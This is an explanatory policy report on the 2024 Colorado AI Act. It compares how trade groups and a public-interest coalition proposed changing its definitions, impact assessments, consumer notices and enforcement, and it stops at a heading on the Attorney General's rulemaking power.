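# Comments to Colorado's Attorney General before rulemaking under the Colorado AI Act

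## The 2024 law and the Attorney General's call for comments

The Colorado AI Act, or Senate Bill 24-205, is a state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important. The legislature passed it on 8 May 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, described it as the first comprehensive US law on high-risk AI systems. Its requirements were to take effect on 1 February 2026.

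The act let the state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, write rules to fill in the details. From 17 September to 30 December 2024, his office took pre-rulemaking comments, which are informal views an agency collects before it publishes draft rules. During those months, many groups were also lobbying a legislative task force to change the act. In May 2026, Polis signed a replacement law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

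### Which systems the law covered

The scope of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) depends on three definitions. A *consequential decision* is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets a job, a home, schooling, insurance, medical care, legal services, a loan or other financial service, or an essential service from the government, or on the cost or terms of any of these. A *high-risk system* is an AI system that makes such a decision or is a *substantial factor* in making it. A factor is substantial if an AI system generated it, it assists in making the decision, and it can alter the outcome.

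Suppose a landlord reads an AI-generated risk score before choosing a tenant. The scoring system is high-risk because the score could change the landlord's choice, and nobody has to show that it did. The legislature also defined "substantial factor" to include any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision.

The act excluded systems that perform a narrow procedural task and some that only detect patterns in past decisions. It also listed 18 kinds of excluded technology, from calculators and spreadsheets to chatbots with a suitable use policy. These 18 exclusions did not apply when the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, so the list removed little that the main definition would have covered. Rice and colleagues thought the sponsor had probably included the list for clarity and to win support.

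*Algorithmic discrimination* meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that resulted from the use of an AI system and disfavoured people on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. Testing one's own system for bias did not count, nor did widening a pool of applicants to increase diversity. The definition included "impact" as well as treatment, and Rice and colleagues read it as covering both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral falls harder on a protected group. In his signing statement, Polis urged legislators to refocus the law on intentional discrimination.

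### What developers and deployers had to do

The act required companies to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but it did not flatly prohibit such discrimination. A company that met the act's specific requirements, and any further ones in the Attorney General's rules, gained a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning that in a suit by the Attorney General, the court would assume the company had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. The rules could therefore add to what a company had to do to earn that protection.

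A *developer* is a business that builds an AI system or substantially modifies one. Developers of high-risk systems owed most of their duties to their customers. They had to give customers documentation on the system's purpose, foreseeable uses, known limits, types of training data and how it was tested for discrimination, along with whatever customers needed to complete an impact assessment. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how they managed the risks. A developer had 90 days to tell the Attorney General and all known customers about the risks if its own testing showed that a system in use had caused, or probably caused, discrimination, or if a customer credibly reported that it had.

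A *deployer* is a business that uses a high-risk system, such as an employer, lender or landlord. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, judged partly against the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. Every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification, they also had to complete an *impact assessment*, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. The legislature did not prescribe a particular bias test. Rice and colleagues noted that this spared companies from an unsuitable metric, but civil-society advocates feared it left businesses too free to declare their own systems fair.

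Deployers also had to review each system annually for discrimination, describe their systems on their websites, and report any discrimination they found to the Attorney General within 90 days. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care and meet the act's requirements for dealing with consumers.

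Before a decision about a consumer, the deployer had to tell the person that a high-risk system was in use, what it was for and what kind of decision was being made. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed and what data it had used. The person could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not the system was high-risk, also had to disclose that it was AI, unless this was obvious.

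Under the law, insurers already subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks under equivalent supervision. Companies could also withhold trade secrets from the disclosures.

### Who could enforce it

Only the Attorney General could enforce the act. It created no *private right of action*, so a rejected tenant or job applicant could not sue under it, though claims under existing civil-rights law remained available. It also had no *right to cure*, a period in which a company can fix a violation after the state points it out and before the state sues. Companies had a narrower affirmative defence if they discovered and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and an international standard, or with a recognised equivalent. The company had to prove all this.

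### A law its own backers had promised to change

The act was under revision almost from the day it was signed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged Polis to veto it, complaining that legislators had rushed it through without assessing its effects on businesses and consumers. The advocacy group Consumer Reports backed the signing but wanted the legislature to strengthen the law, especially its enforcement, before it took effect. Polis signed with reservations. He told stakeholders to use the time before the start date to "fine tune the provisions", a passage Weiser (2024) later quoted in *Developing a True North for Regulating AI*.

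In June 2024 Polis, Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, went further. In an open letter they promised "a process to revise the new law" and reduce its unintended consequences. As Weiser later summarised it, the letter named five areas of work:

- refining the definition of high-risk AI
- focusing mainly on developers of high-risk systems, rather than on deployers, including small companies
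- moving from affirmative disclosure duties to traditional after-the-fact review and enforcement
- specifying that consumers' appeals go to the Attorney General's office for possible investigation and, where relevant, to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission
- finding ways to keep Colorado welcoming to innovation and a technology hub

If carried out in full, this programme would have removed or weakened much of what the act required of deployers. None of its five items would clearly have strengthened consumer protection. Industry groups therefore began the autumn with a written commitment from the governor, the act's sponsor and the Attorney General that broadly favoured them, while consumer and labour groups had to defend existing provisions as well as ask for new ones.

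In 2024, the legislature created the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force through a companion bill, HB 24-1468, as the formal venue for proposing amendments to the act. Rodriguez chaired the task force.

### What the Attorney General asked

In a speech on 17 September 2024, the day the comment period opened, Weiser said his office aimed to protect consumers, welcome entrepreneurs and encourage innovation. He favoured a "harm principle", which weighs a technology's harms against its benefits, over the precautionary approach he associated with the European Union. He warned that a careless definition of AI could lead to the regulation of much ordinary software, and that broad duties on deployers could reach almost every public and private organisation. He also worried that Colorado would fall out of step with other states.

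Weiser, who would enforce the act, said it had passed very late in the session, with less consultation than the state's 2021 privacy law had received. He left open whether protection against discrimination should come from proactive duties, such as disclosure, or from review after the fact, and he would add nothing to existing safeguards if they were sufficient. He was open to some of the act's duties, however. He recalled that Colorado had led 23 states in telling the US Commerce Department that transparency, testing and assessment requirements were promising, and that impact assessments and outside audits could be useful for high-risk AI.

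The Colorado Department of Law, which is Weiser's office, made its detailed request for comments in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act*. The Department called the act the Anti-Discrimination in AI Law, or ADAI, and offered five principles for its rules: protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, encourage innovation, harmonise with other legal frameworks, clarify ambiguities, and make compliance efficient. These principles can conflict. For example, a rule that spells out exactly what an impact assessment must contain is clear, but it may be burdensome or clash with another state's version.

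The Department sorted its questions into nine groups, beginning with overarching matters and ending with an open invitation to raise anything else. On definitions, it asked whether "substantial factor" was clear enough and how to keep "high-risk" from being read too broadly or too narrowly. In separate groups for developers and deployers, it asked for facts about current practice, such as how often companies use purchased systems without customising them and what testing they do first. It also asked about the benefits and burdens of reporting discrimination to the state and of letting consumers appeal.

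A shorter group of questions covered the costs of impact assessments, the barriers they raise for newcomers, and whether standard templates would help. The remaining groups covered consumer disclosures, enforcement and overlap with laws elsewhere. The Department added that its questions did not mean the Attorney General was "predisposed to any position or action".

Throughout its call for comments, the Department asked commenters to say which problems should be addressed in regulations and which needed amendments to the act. It also invited suggestions for amendments, noting that leaders of the bill had committed to consider revisions in the coming session.

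This made the comments relevant to the legislature, because the Attorney General could do only so much alone. The act let him make rules "as necessary" to implement and enforce it, and named six subjects:

- developer documentation
- notices and disclosures
- risk management programmes
- impact assessments
- the rebuttable presumptions
- the affirmative defence

Within those limits, a rule could explain when a score counts as a substantial factor or standardise the form of an assessment, but only the legislature could remove a duty from the statute, let individuals sue, or move the start date. The Department asked no questions about the start date. Companies that wanted a narrower law or more time, and advocates who wanted a private right of action, could still use their answers to Weiser as drafts of what they wanted from the legislature. Weiser had already publicly promised to work on revisions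 with the senator who chaired the task force.

### Who commented, and where

According to the web page that invited the comments, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Anti-Discrimination in AI law* (2024), the office would post them online and they "may be added" to the official rulemaking record. Comments on formal draft rules, by contrast, enter that record automatically, and the formal stage also includes at least one public hearing.

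The online portal that held the 2024 submissions can no longer be read, and the office's web pages on the two rulemakings neither count the comments nor list who filed them. It is therefore not possible to say reliably how many people commented or which side was in the majority. The office later held another round of informal comments, which closed on 13 July 2026, but that round concerned the replacement law and a separate act on chatbots, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

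BSA, a trade association for business software companies, lists on its website a submission to the Attorney General dated 26 December 2024, four days before the deadline (BSA, 2024). BSA introduced the comments as insights from the enterprise software sector.

Organisations set out what they wanted more fully in papers they addressed to the legislature and its task force in the same weeks. In *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a presentation to the task force on 16 September, BSA praised the act for concentrating on high-risk uses and for distinguishing developers from deployers. On 18 December it gave the task force *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a redline, or marked-up copy of the statute, with its preferred wording. BSA filed with Weiser eight days later. The redline is good evidence of BSA's position that month, though the two documents had different readers and may not match.

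Two days later the task force received *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a joint draft from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The first is a state technology trade group, the second is a national one, and the third represents Colorado business generally. Their draft goes through the act provision by provision, with new wording and a short justification for each change. The groups marked it as subject to further changes, and their proposal on "substantial factor" was still under review. Champoux (2024) presented the groups' case to the task force the same day in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*. The first slide after the title was the June statement from Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez. The task force also received *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter from Chamber of Progress, another technology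 industry association. The letter is dated 17 December 2025, apparently a mistake for 2024.

On the other side, a coalition of 13 labour, consumer, civil-rights, privacy and other public-interest groups sent the Colorado legislature an open letter dated 10 December, as Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024) reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a signatory, wrote in *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024) that the letter aimed to strengthen the act before it took effect. In the letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), the groups asked policymakers to keep the act's strongest provisions, including its broad scope, its impact assessments and the right to appeal to a human. The Public Interest Coalition, whose members included Consumer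 Reports and TechEquity Action, praised the same provisions in nearly the same words in its slides for the task force. It is unclear whether the coalition's members, or the trade groups behind the joint draft, also filed comments with Weiser's office.

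## The dispute over which systems and decisions the law should cover

Most duties in the Colorado AI Act fell only on businesses that built or used high-risk systems, so changing a few words in the definitions could free a company from nearly all of them. The Colorado Department of Law asked commenters whether the definitions of "developer" and "deployer" were sufficient, whether the act should account for other roles, and which existing laws could guide its reading of "high-risk". Those comments are no longer online, so this section instead compares wording from the groups' drafts and slides for the legislative task force.

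### What would count as discrimination

In their joint draft for the task force, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce proposed changing the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. They replaced "unlawful differential treatment or impact" with "a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination laws". They called the original phrase potentially vague and wanted one standard across discrimination law. They also added citizenship status to the list of protected characteristics. BSA proposed no change to this definition.

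The change might have had little effect, because the act already required the treatment or impact to be unlawful. But the act did not say which law made them unlawful, so a court could have read it as setting its own standard, for instance in a field where older statutes forbid only intentional discrimination. The joint draft would have ruled out that reading, though violating an existing ban on disparate impact would still have counted as discrimination.

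The public-interest coalition thought the act was too weak because it relied on a duty of care. In its slides for the task force, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, it asked for a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. It argued that American law forbids discrimination regardless of how much care the offender took, and that a laxer standard for AI made little sense when one biased system could harm thousands or millions of people.

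### Which decisions would count

Both industry drafts narrowed the definition of "consequential decision". BSA's redline required a decision "made by a deployer" that affects a consumer's eligibility for a job, loan or other listed benefit and results in the consumer getting or not getting it. In an April 2024 letter, BSA had already asked legislators to focus on eligibility and warned against applying the law too broadly. But the redline appears to keep the act's reference to "cost or terms", so it is unclear whether it would have covered a decision to charge a qualified borrower a higher interest rate.

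The joint draft went through the list of fields:

- **Employment** would count only where the decision significantly affected hiring, promotion, termination or pay.
- **Education** would mean access, admission or enrolment at an institution, and no longer an "education opportunity".
- **Housing** would mean buying or renting a primary residence.

The draft also seems to drop legal services from the list. Its sponsors said they were removing vague and overly broad terms that had caused uncertainty about the law's scope.

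Some of these changes would have narrowed the act as well as clarified it. The act could have covered software that assigns shifts or warehouse tasks if it significantly affected the terms of someone's job, but the joint draft would have covered it only if it also affected one of the four listed matters. The draft might similarly have excluded a system that awards scholarships to enrolled students. Labour groups had reason to resist, since the coalition's slides listed management algorithms that threaten workers' health and safety among the harms of AI.

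### When a system would become high-risk

The largest differences concerned how closely a system had to be connected to a decision.

| Text | Which systems it would cover |
|---|---|
| The act as passed | Systems that make a consequential decision, or whose output assists in one and can alter the outcome |
| BSA's redline | Systems that someone specifically designed or substantially modified for the purpose of making a consequential decision |
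| The joint industry draft | The same systems as the act, minus new exemptions, with the wording of "substantial factor" still open |
| The coalition's preferred model, from California's AB 2885 | Systems whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people |

BSA's version depended on a system's purpose, whereas the act's depended on its use. BSA had told the task force in September that the act could "sweep in a broad range of companies" that do not develop high-risk systems. If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to grade job applications, for example, the chatbot becomes a substantial factor in hiring, and its maker may become the developer of a high-risk system without having planned for that use. BSA's test would protect the maker. The weakness of a purpose test is that sellers largely decide how to describe a product's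 purpose, so a company that sells software for ranking applicants can present it as advice to recruiters.

BSA also narrowed the definition of "substantial factor" by deleting "assists in making" and replacing "is capable of altering the outcome" with "alters the outcome". This change would have mattered mostly for provisions such as the duty to notify consumers, because BSA's main definition of a high-risk system no longer used the term. But that duty applies before the decision, when nobody can yet know whether the AI output will alter it. BSA also seems to have kept the act's clause that counts any AI-generated content used as a basis for the decision as a substantial factor. That clause is much broader than "alters the outcome", and BSA did not reconcile the two in its redline.

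The joint draft kept the act's main definition but added exemptions. It added data security systems, infrastructure optimisation tools and "other internal business operations tools" to the list of technologies that lose their exemption once they become a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Two other exemptions, which had no such limit, would have covered systems meant to improve the result of a completed human activity and systems meant to perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision. A vendor could plausibly call any score that a manager reads before deciding "preparatory".

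The groups had not settled on wording for "substantial factor", though Champoux presented it to the task force as one of their key proposals. The 2026 replacement law replaced the term with a test based on the words "materially influence". The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) compared the new wording with that of the 2024 law.

Chamber of Progress objected to the whole approach. It told the task force that any rigorous definition of AI would cover nearly all consumer software, and it called the act's long list of exceptions an implicit admission of this. It also said that Colorado startups feared the act would cover them even if their products had no clear connection to civil rights, and that stricter rules for online conduct would give companies a reason to discriminate offline. It wanted legislators to address harms sector by sector and opposed extending the act to more businesses.

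The coalition replied to this kind of complaint by calling the definition of "artificial intelligence system" a distraction. It said the term mattered on its own only for the duty to tell consumers they were dealing with AI. That understates the term's role, because the act also used it to define high-risk systems, developers and algorithmic discrimination. But the coalition was right that most of the dispute was about what made an AI system high-risk.

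Most of the coalition's members would have preferred a definition even wider than the act's. Besides the California wording, the coalition pointed to a Texas bill under which a "contributing factor" needed only to be intended for consideration, alone or with other criteria. It warned that it would propose these broader versions if legislators reopened the definitions. It also said many of the exemptions appeared to come from a Connecticut bill and the EU's AI Act, both of which covered far more uses of AI than Colorado's law did. Consumer Reports had already complained that the exemption for a "narrow procedural task" did not define the phrase.

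### Who would answer for a system

The joint industry draft limited "developer" to businesses that build or modify high-risk systems for use in Colorado. This could have freed makers of ordinary chatbots from having to disclose that the chatbots were AI. It would otherwise have changed little, because the act's main duties for developers already concerned only high-risk systems.

BSA went further, defining developers as businesses that make a system publicly available in Colorado and either design it to be high-risk, substantially modify a high-risk system, or turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. It added that deployers, and businesses that became developers by modifying a high-risk system, should be responsible only for the risks they introduced and the information they held.

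Both sides of that line depended on what counted as a substantial modification. The act defined this as a deliberate change that created any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The joint draft required a material increase in a known risk. BSA's definition still covered foreseeable risks but, for systems that were already high-risk, required a change to their core capabilities that materially increased those risks.

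The joint draft's sponsors complained that the act expected developers to predict how others would use their systems, which was only partly true. The developer's duty of care was already limited to risks from "intended and contracted uses", but the act also required developers to document reasonably foreseeable uses and the steps they had taken against risks from foreseeable deployment. The sponsors wanted to remove "reasonably foreseeable" throughout the developer provisions. That would have made developers' obligations more predictable, but it would also have rewarded developers for testing less, since they would then know of fewer risks.

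### One hiring tool under the competing definitions

Suppose an employer has one vacancy and 400 applicants. An AI tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The other 350 applicants lose their chance without anyone reading their applications.

Under the act as passed, the tool was almost certainly high-risk. AI generated the ranking, the ranking assisted in hiring, and the difference between 50th and 51st place could change who got the job. The vendor's best defense would have been to argue that sorting applications is a narrow procedural task.

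Under BSA's redline, the answer depends on what the vendor built the tool to do. A tool designed to reject applicants arguably had the purpose of making a consequential decision. If the vendor designed the tool to suggest a reading order, the vendor could say that the recruiter made the decision, including the decision to stop at 50.

The "alters the outcome" test is harder still to apply, because BSA's wording leaves unclear what counts as the outcome. If it means the job offer, the ranking changed the result for at most one of the 350 unread applicants, since with one vacancy at least 349 would have missed out even if the recruiter had read every application. If dropping someone from the pile counts as a decision in itself, the ranking may have altered the outcome for all 350.

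The joint industry draft might have exempted the tool as preparatory. Both of the coalition's models would have covered it. The California wording would apply because the ranking assists human judgment and materially affects applicants, and the Texas wording would apply because the employer intends the recruiter to consider the ranking.

The texts differ more sharply if the recruiter reads all 400 applications but sees each person's rank beside the name. The act and the coalition's models would still cover the tool, because the rank could sway the recruiter. The vendor would have a much stronger case against coverage under BSA's purpose test, because a human now considers every applicant. The California wording would also cover a ranking produced by ordinary statistical modelling, whereas the act required a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs.

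### The coalition's argument about secrecy

An applicant ranked 200th cannot tell which of these things happened. This was the coalition's main argument against narrowing "substantial factor" or replacing it with "controlling factor", a phrase that neither industry draft used in its definitions. The coalition reasoned that companies have strong motives to hide automated decisions, which are unpopular and attract regulators' attention. If the law applies only when AI dominates a decision, an employer can in effect opt out by privately concluding that its recruiter has the final say and disclosing nothing. Outsiders who do not know the tool exists cannot challenge that conclusion.

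As evidence, the coalition pointed to New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023. Employers that use covered tools to screen people for jobs in the city must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days ahead, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a reference page from the vendor Bias Audit USA. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making. The coalition read this phrase to mean tools that effectively replace the human or otherwise dominate the decision.

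The coalition cited *Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would find. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audit reports, and 13 (3.3%) had posted the required notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers came from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society, and Consumer Reports. Consumer Reports belonged to the coalition, so the study was not wholly independent of the group that cited it.

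The study does not support the coalition's statement to the task force that companies had "almost totally ignored" the New York law. Its researchers stressed that employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law applied to them, so a missing audit could not show a violation. Some of the 391 employers may have used no automated tool, and others may have used one that the law did not cover.

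The narrow definition probably explains part of the silence. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Jacob Metcalf, a co-author, as saying employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they were in scope. The city first proposed covering most automated hiring tools but later narrowed the rule. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some employers openly say their tools fall outside it. If those employers are right, they are not evading the law, but it does not protect their applicants. That would support the coalition's preference for a broad definition but not its suspicion of bad faith.

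Low use of the tools is a weaker explanation. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers stopped using them because of the law. But Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found only 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies used automated hiring tools, according to an industry report. Abandonment alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The gap still does not measure evasion, because the industry figure does not show how many companies used the tools for New York jobs or relied on them heavily enough for the law to apply.

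The evidence for weak enforcement is stronger. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Langley reports that the city flagged one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These were not proven violations, and 32 companies are too few to represent the city's employers, but the difference suggests that officials were missing problems they could have found under the existing definition. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

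The audit also supports the coalition's point about secrecy. The city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. A broader definition would not by itself stop employers from hiding their tools, but those who were caught could no longer use the excuse that the tool was only one factor among many. The coalition blamed New York's results on narrow scope "combined with weak enforcement" and asked Colorado for strict disclosure duties backed by strong enforcement.

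## The dispute over impact assessments, disclosure, enforcement and delay

Narrower definitions would have taken many companies out of the Colorado AI Act. The groups also disagreed about what the act should require of companies it still covered. The legislative task force heard from both sides on 20 December 2024 (Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, 2025). The Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and TechNet sat on one panel. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports spoke for the public-interest groups on another.

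Weiser's office had asked the public about the same duties, but the demands below come from papers the groups wrote for the task force or for legislators. BSA's later comments to the Attorney General may have differed from its task-force redline.

### Impact assessments

The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce proposed in their joint draft limiting impact assessments to one a year, which would have overridden the act's requirement for another within 90 days of a substantial modification. They called it unnecessarily burdensome to assess a system more often, or to keep assessing one that had not materially changed.

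The limit would have mattered most for systems that change quickly. Suppose a lender finishes its assessment in January and substantially modifies its scoring model in March. The act required the lender to assess the new version by June, but the joint draft would have let it wait until the following January.

The trade groups also wanted to shorten the record-keeping period. The act made deployers keep their assessments for three years after a system's "final deployment". The groups objected that companies upgrade and re-release software continuously, so the final deployment is hard to date and companies could have to keep records for too long. Their draft counted the three years from the completion of the assessment. An employer that used one tool from 2026 to 2034 could then have discarded its first assessment in 2029. A clearer definition of "final deployment" would have fixed the vagueness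 without letting employers discard assessments of tools they were still using.

The act already accepted an impact assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect, so their request to accept work done for other laws was only partly new. The joint draft extended this to deployers' other documentation and to developers' documentation. Under the act, following NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework was only one consideration in judging whether a company's risk programme was reasonable. The joint draft presumed that systems conforming to such a framework met the act's related requirements on risk management.

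BSA disagreed with the other trade groups here. Its *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (2024), a statement from the day the bill passed, praised impact assessments and risk management programmes as "meaningful tools" against discrimination. BSA's redline for the task force left the timing, contents and record-keeping of assessments as enacted. One likely reason is that BSA represents business software makers, while the duty to write assessments fell mainly on their customers. However, BSA's narrower definition of a high-risk system would have reduced the number of assessments.

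The public-interest coalition wanted each assessment to cover more. The act asked deployers to analyse only the risk of algorithmic discrimination. In its slides for the task force, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, the coalition added four other risks:

- barriers for people who are pregnant, breastfeeding or disabled, with the accommodations that could reduce them
- unfair or deceptive trade practices
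- breaches of labour law, including the rules on wages, workplace safety and the right to organise
- offensive intrusions on people's privacy for which Colorado law provides a remedy

The coalition also asked companies to test for validity, meaning whether a system measures what the company uses it to measure. A tool that scored job applicants at random could pass a discrimination test because it would treat every group alike, but it would still reject good candidates for no reason. The coalition compared this with consumer credit, where it said wrong information and flawed inferences had been the main motive for disclosure laws. However, its proposed wording had no separate item for validity and did not specify what a company would have to show.

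The joint draft did not directly address this longer list, though its sponsors clearly thought the existing assessments required enough. Neither the draft nor the coalition's slides gave a figure for the cost of an assessment, which the Colorado Department of Law had asked commenters about.

### What a rejected person would be told

The act entitled a rejected person to reasons, data correction and an appeal. The joint draft would replace these with two statements. One would tell the person that AI had been a substantial factor in the rejection and identify the system. The other would explain how to report concerns to the Attorney General, who would have to review these reports and use them in deciding whom to investigate.

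The trade groups argued that these reports would help the Attorney General spot trends among companies, industries and systems. That is an advantage, because an employer hearing one appeal at a time may never notice a pattern. The groups could also cite the June letter, in which Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez suggested directing appeals to the Attorney General's office.

But the new route would have done little for the person who was turned down. If a tenant-screening system confused an applicant with someone whom another landlord had evicted, the act would have required the landlord to disclose the type and source of the data, let the applicant correct it, and offer an appeal. Under the joint draft, the applicant would have learned only the name of the software. They could have complained to the state, but without knowing about the false eviction record. BSA left in place the act's requirements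 to give reasons, allow correction and offer an appeal.

The coalition thought even the act's notices were too thin. According to CPR News' *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination* (2024), Gedye worried that the notice before a decision would not let consumers understand how the company would make it. The act called for a plain-language description of the system but did not say what the description had to contain. The coalition's version would have had to explain:

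- which personal characteristics the system measures, and how
- why those characteristics are relevant to the decision
- what people do in the process and how the automated parts inform the decision
- where to find a web page on the system's logic, its data sources and the results of the latest impact assessment

The coalition said vendors already routinely gave prospective clients this information. It considered early notice especially important for people with disabilities, presumably because they may need to request an accommodation before the system evaluates them.

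The coalition also wanted explanations that people could act on. It modeled this request on Minnesota's privacy law, which entitles people to learn what they might have done to get a different decision and what they might do in future. In its slides, the coalition asked for such explanations "when possible", but also said that companies should not use a system whose decisions they could not explain this way. The stricter version might have ruled out systems that rely heavily on things people cannot change, such as the length of their credit history.

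The coalition also objected to a clause that let deployers refuse an appeal when it was "not in the best interest of the consumer". The act gave the example of a delay that might endanger someone's life or safety, but did not limit the clause to such cases. The coalition asked why the deployer should decide what was in the consumer's interest.

### Self-reporting and trade secrets

The trade groups wanted to delete deployers' duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General because making a company report itself "may be legally problematic", depending on the circumstances. They also wanted to end developers' routine reports to the Attorney General, but apparently to keep developers' duty to warn customers.

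BSA's redline also deleted the deployer's duty. It went further on developers, removing the provision that required them to warn customers as well as the state. A vendor that found bias in its hiring software after selling it would have had no specific duty to alert the employers using it, although the general duty of reasonable care would have remained.

The joint draft also restricted the Attorney General's access to documents. The act let him demand a company's impact assessments, risk policy or developer documentation at any time. The trade groups wanted to require reasonable cause to believe the company had violated the law. They said this matched other compliance regimes, in which companies keep records and hand them over only when an investigation requires them. They also wanted to let companies request 45 days beyond the 90 they already had to respond.

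Each of these changes is defensible on its own, but together they would have made violations hard to find. The Attorney General could not have inspected assessments without evidence of a violation, companies would not have reported discrimination to him, and rejected applicants would not have known why they were rejected. He would have had to rely largely on complaints from people who knew little more than that a company had used AI.

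The argument over trade secrets began with the original bill. According to the coalition, that version let companies withhold trade secrets and anything else they considered "confidential or proprietary". The coalition called this a red line, because companies could call almost anything confidential or proprietary. The act's compromise protected trade secrets and information that other laws shielded from disclosure, and required deployers to tell consumers when they withheld something and why.

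The joint draft restored the words "confidential or proprietary". Its sponsors said some sensitive information falls outside Colorado's statutory definition of a trade secret, and pointed to similar wording in a Connecticut bill. They kept the duty to tell consumers about withheld information. BSA did not change the compromise.

The coalition replied that it had never thought the exemption necessary because, in its view, the act did not require anyone to publish or file anything that could plausibly be a trade secret. If legislators reopened the clause, the coalition would push to remove the exemption. It gave the same warning about the act as a whole. Labour and consumer groups had opposed the original bill and regarded many provisions that industry now wanted to change as concessions they had already made.

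### Enforcement

The trade groups wanted the Attorney General to send a company a notice describing its violation and how to fix it, and to sue only if the company had not fixed it within 90 days. They argued that this would encourage compliance instead of punishing companies that acted in good faith but missed a technical requirement of a novel law.

The groups described this as restoring a right to cure from earlier versions of the bill, but their version was more generous to companies. An earlier text, Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), gave companies 60 days, and only if the Attorney General or a district attorney determined that a cure was possible. The joint draft had no such condition. The condition matters because a company can add a missing notice to its website within 90 days but cannot easily cure a year of discriminatory rejections after other people have taken the jobs.

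The coalition also used the phrase "right to cure", though the act gave only an affirmative defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves. The coalition wanted to limit the defence to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that the company could not have discovered through reasonable diligence. Read strictly, the last condition would nearly have abolished the defence, because a company could use the defence only if it had discovered the violation through feedback, testing or internal review. The coalition may have meant that the company could not have discovered the violation sooner.

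The two sides also wanted to move the legal standard in opposite directions. The act presumed that a compliant company had used reasonable care but let the state rebut that presumption. The joint draft would have "deemed" such a company to have used reasonable care, which seems to leave the state no room to argue otherwise. The coalition's proposed ban on discriminatory systems would have made a company's care irrelevant.

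In its account of the coalition's letter, Consumer Reports also criticised "unnecessary and overbroad rebuttable presumptions". In a later one-page summary, Consumer Reports (2025) argued that the presumption would cause confusion in discrimination claims and signal a lower standard for algorithms. The argument about confusion is weaker, because the act limited the presumption to the Attorney General's own suits and did not change claims under other laws.

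The coalition's largest demand was to let individuals and local district attorneys sue under the act. The act classed violations as unfair trade practices, for which consumers can normally sue, but barred consumers from doing so. The coalition proposed deleting that bar and the Attorney General's exclusive enforcement authority. It argued that too many laws had failed because of weak enforcement and called state privacy laws "woefully underenforced", though its slides included no figures.

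The trade groups kept the bar on private suits. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's main sponsors and a member of the task force, explained the act's limits to CPR News before she had seen the coalition's letter. She said the act was a first step and that its backers had needed to compromise to pass it.

### The Attorney General's power to make rules

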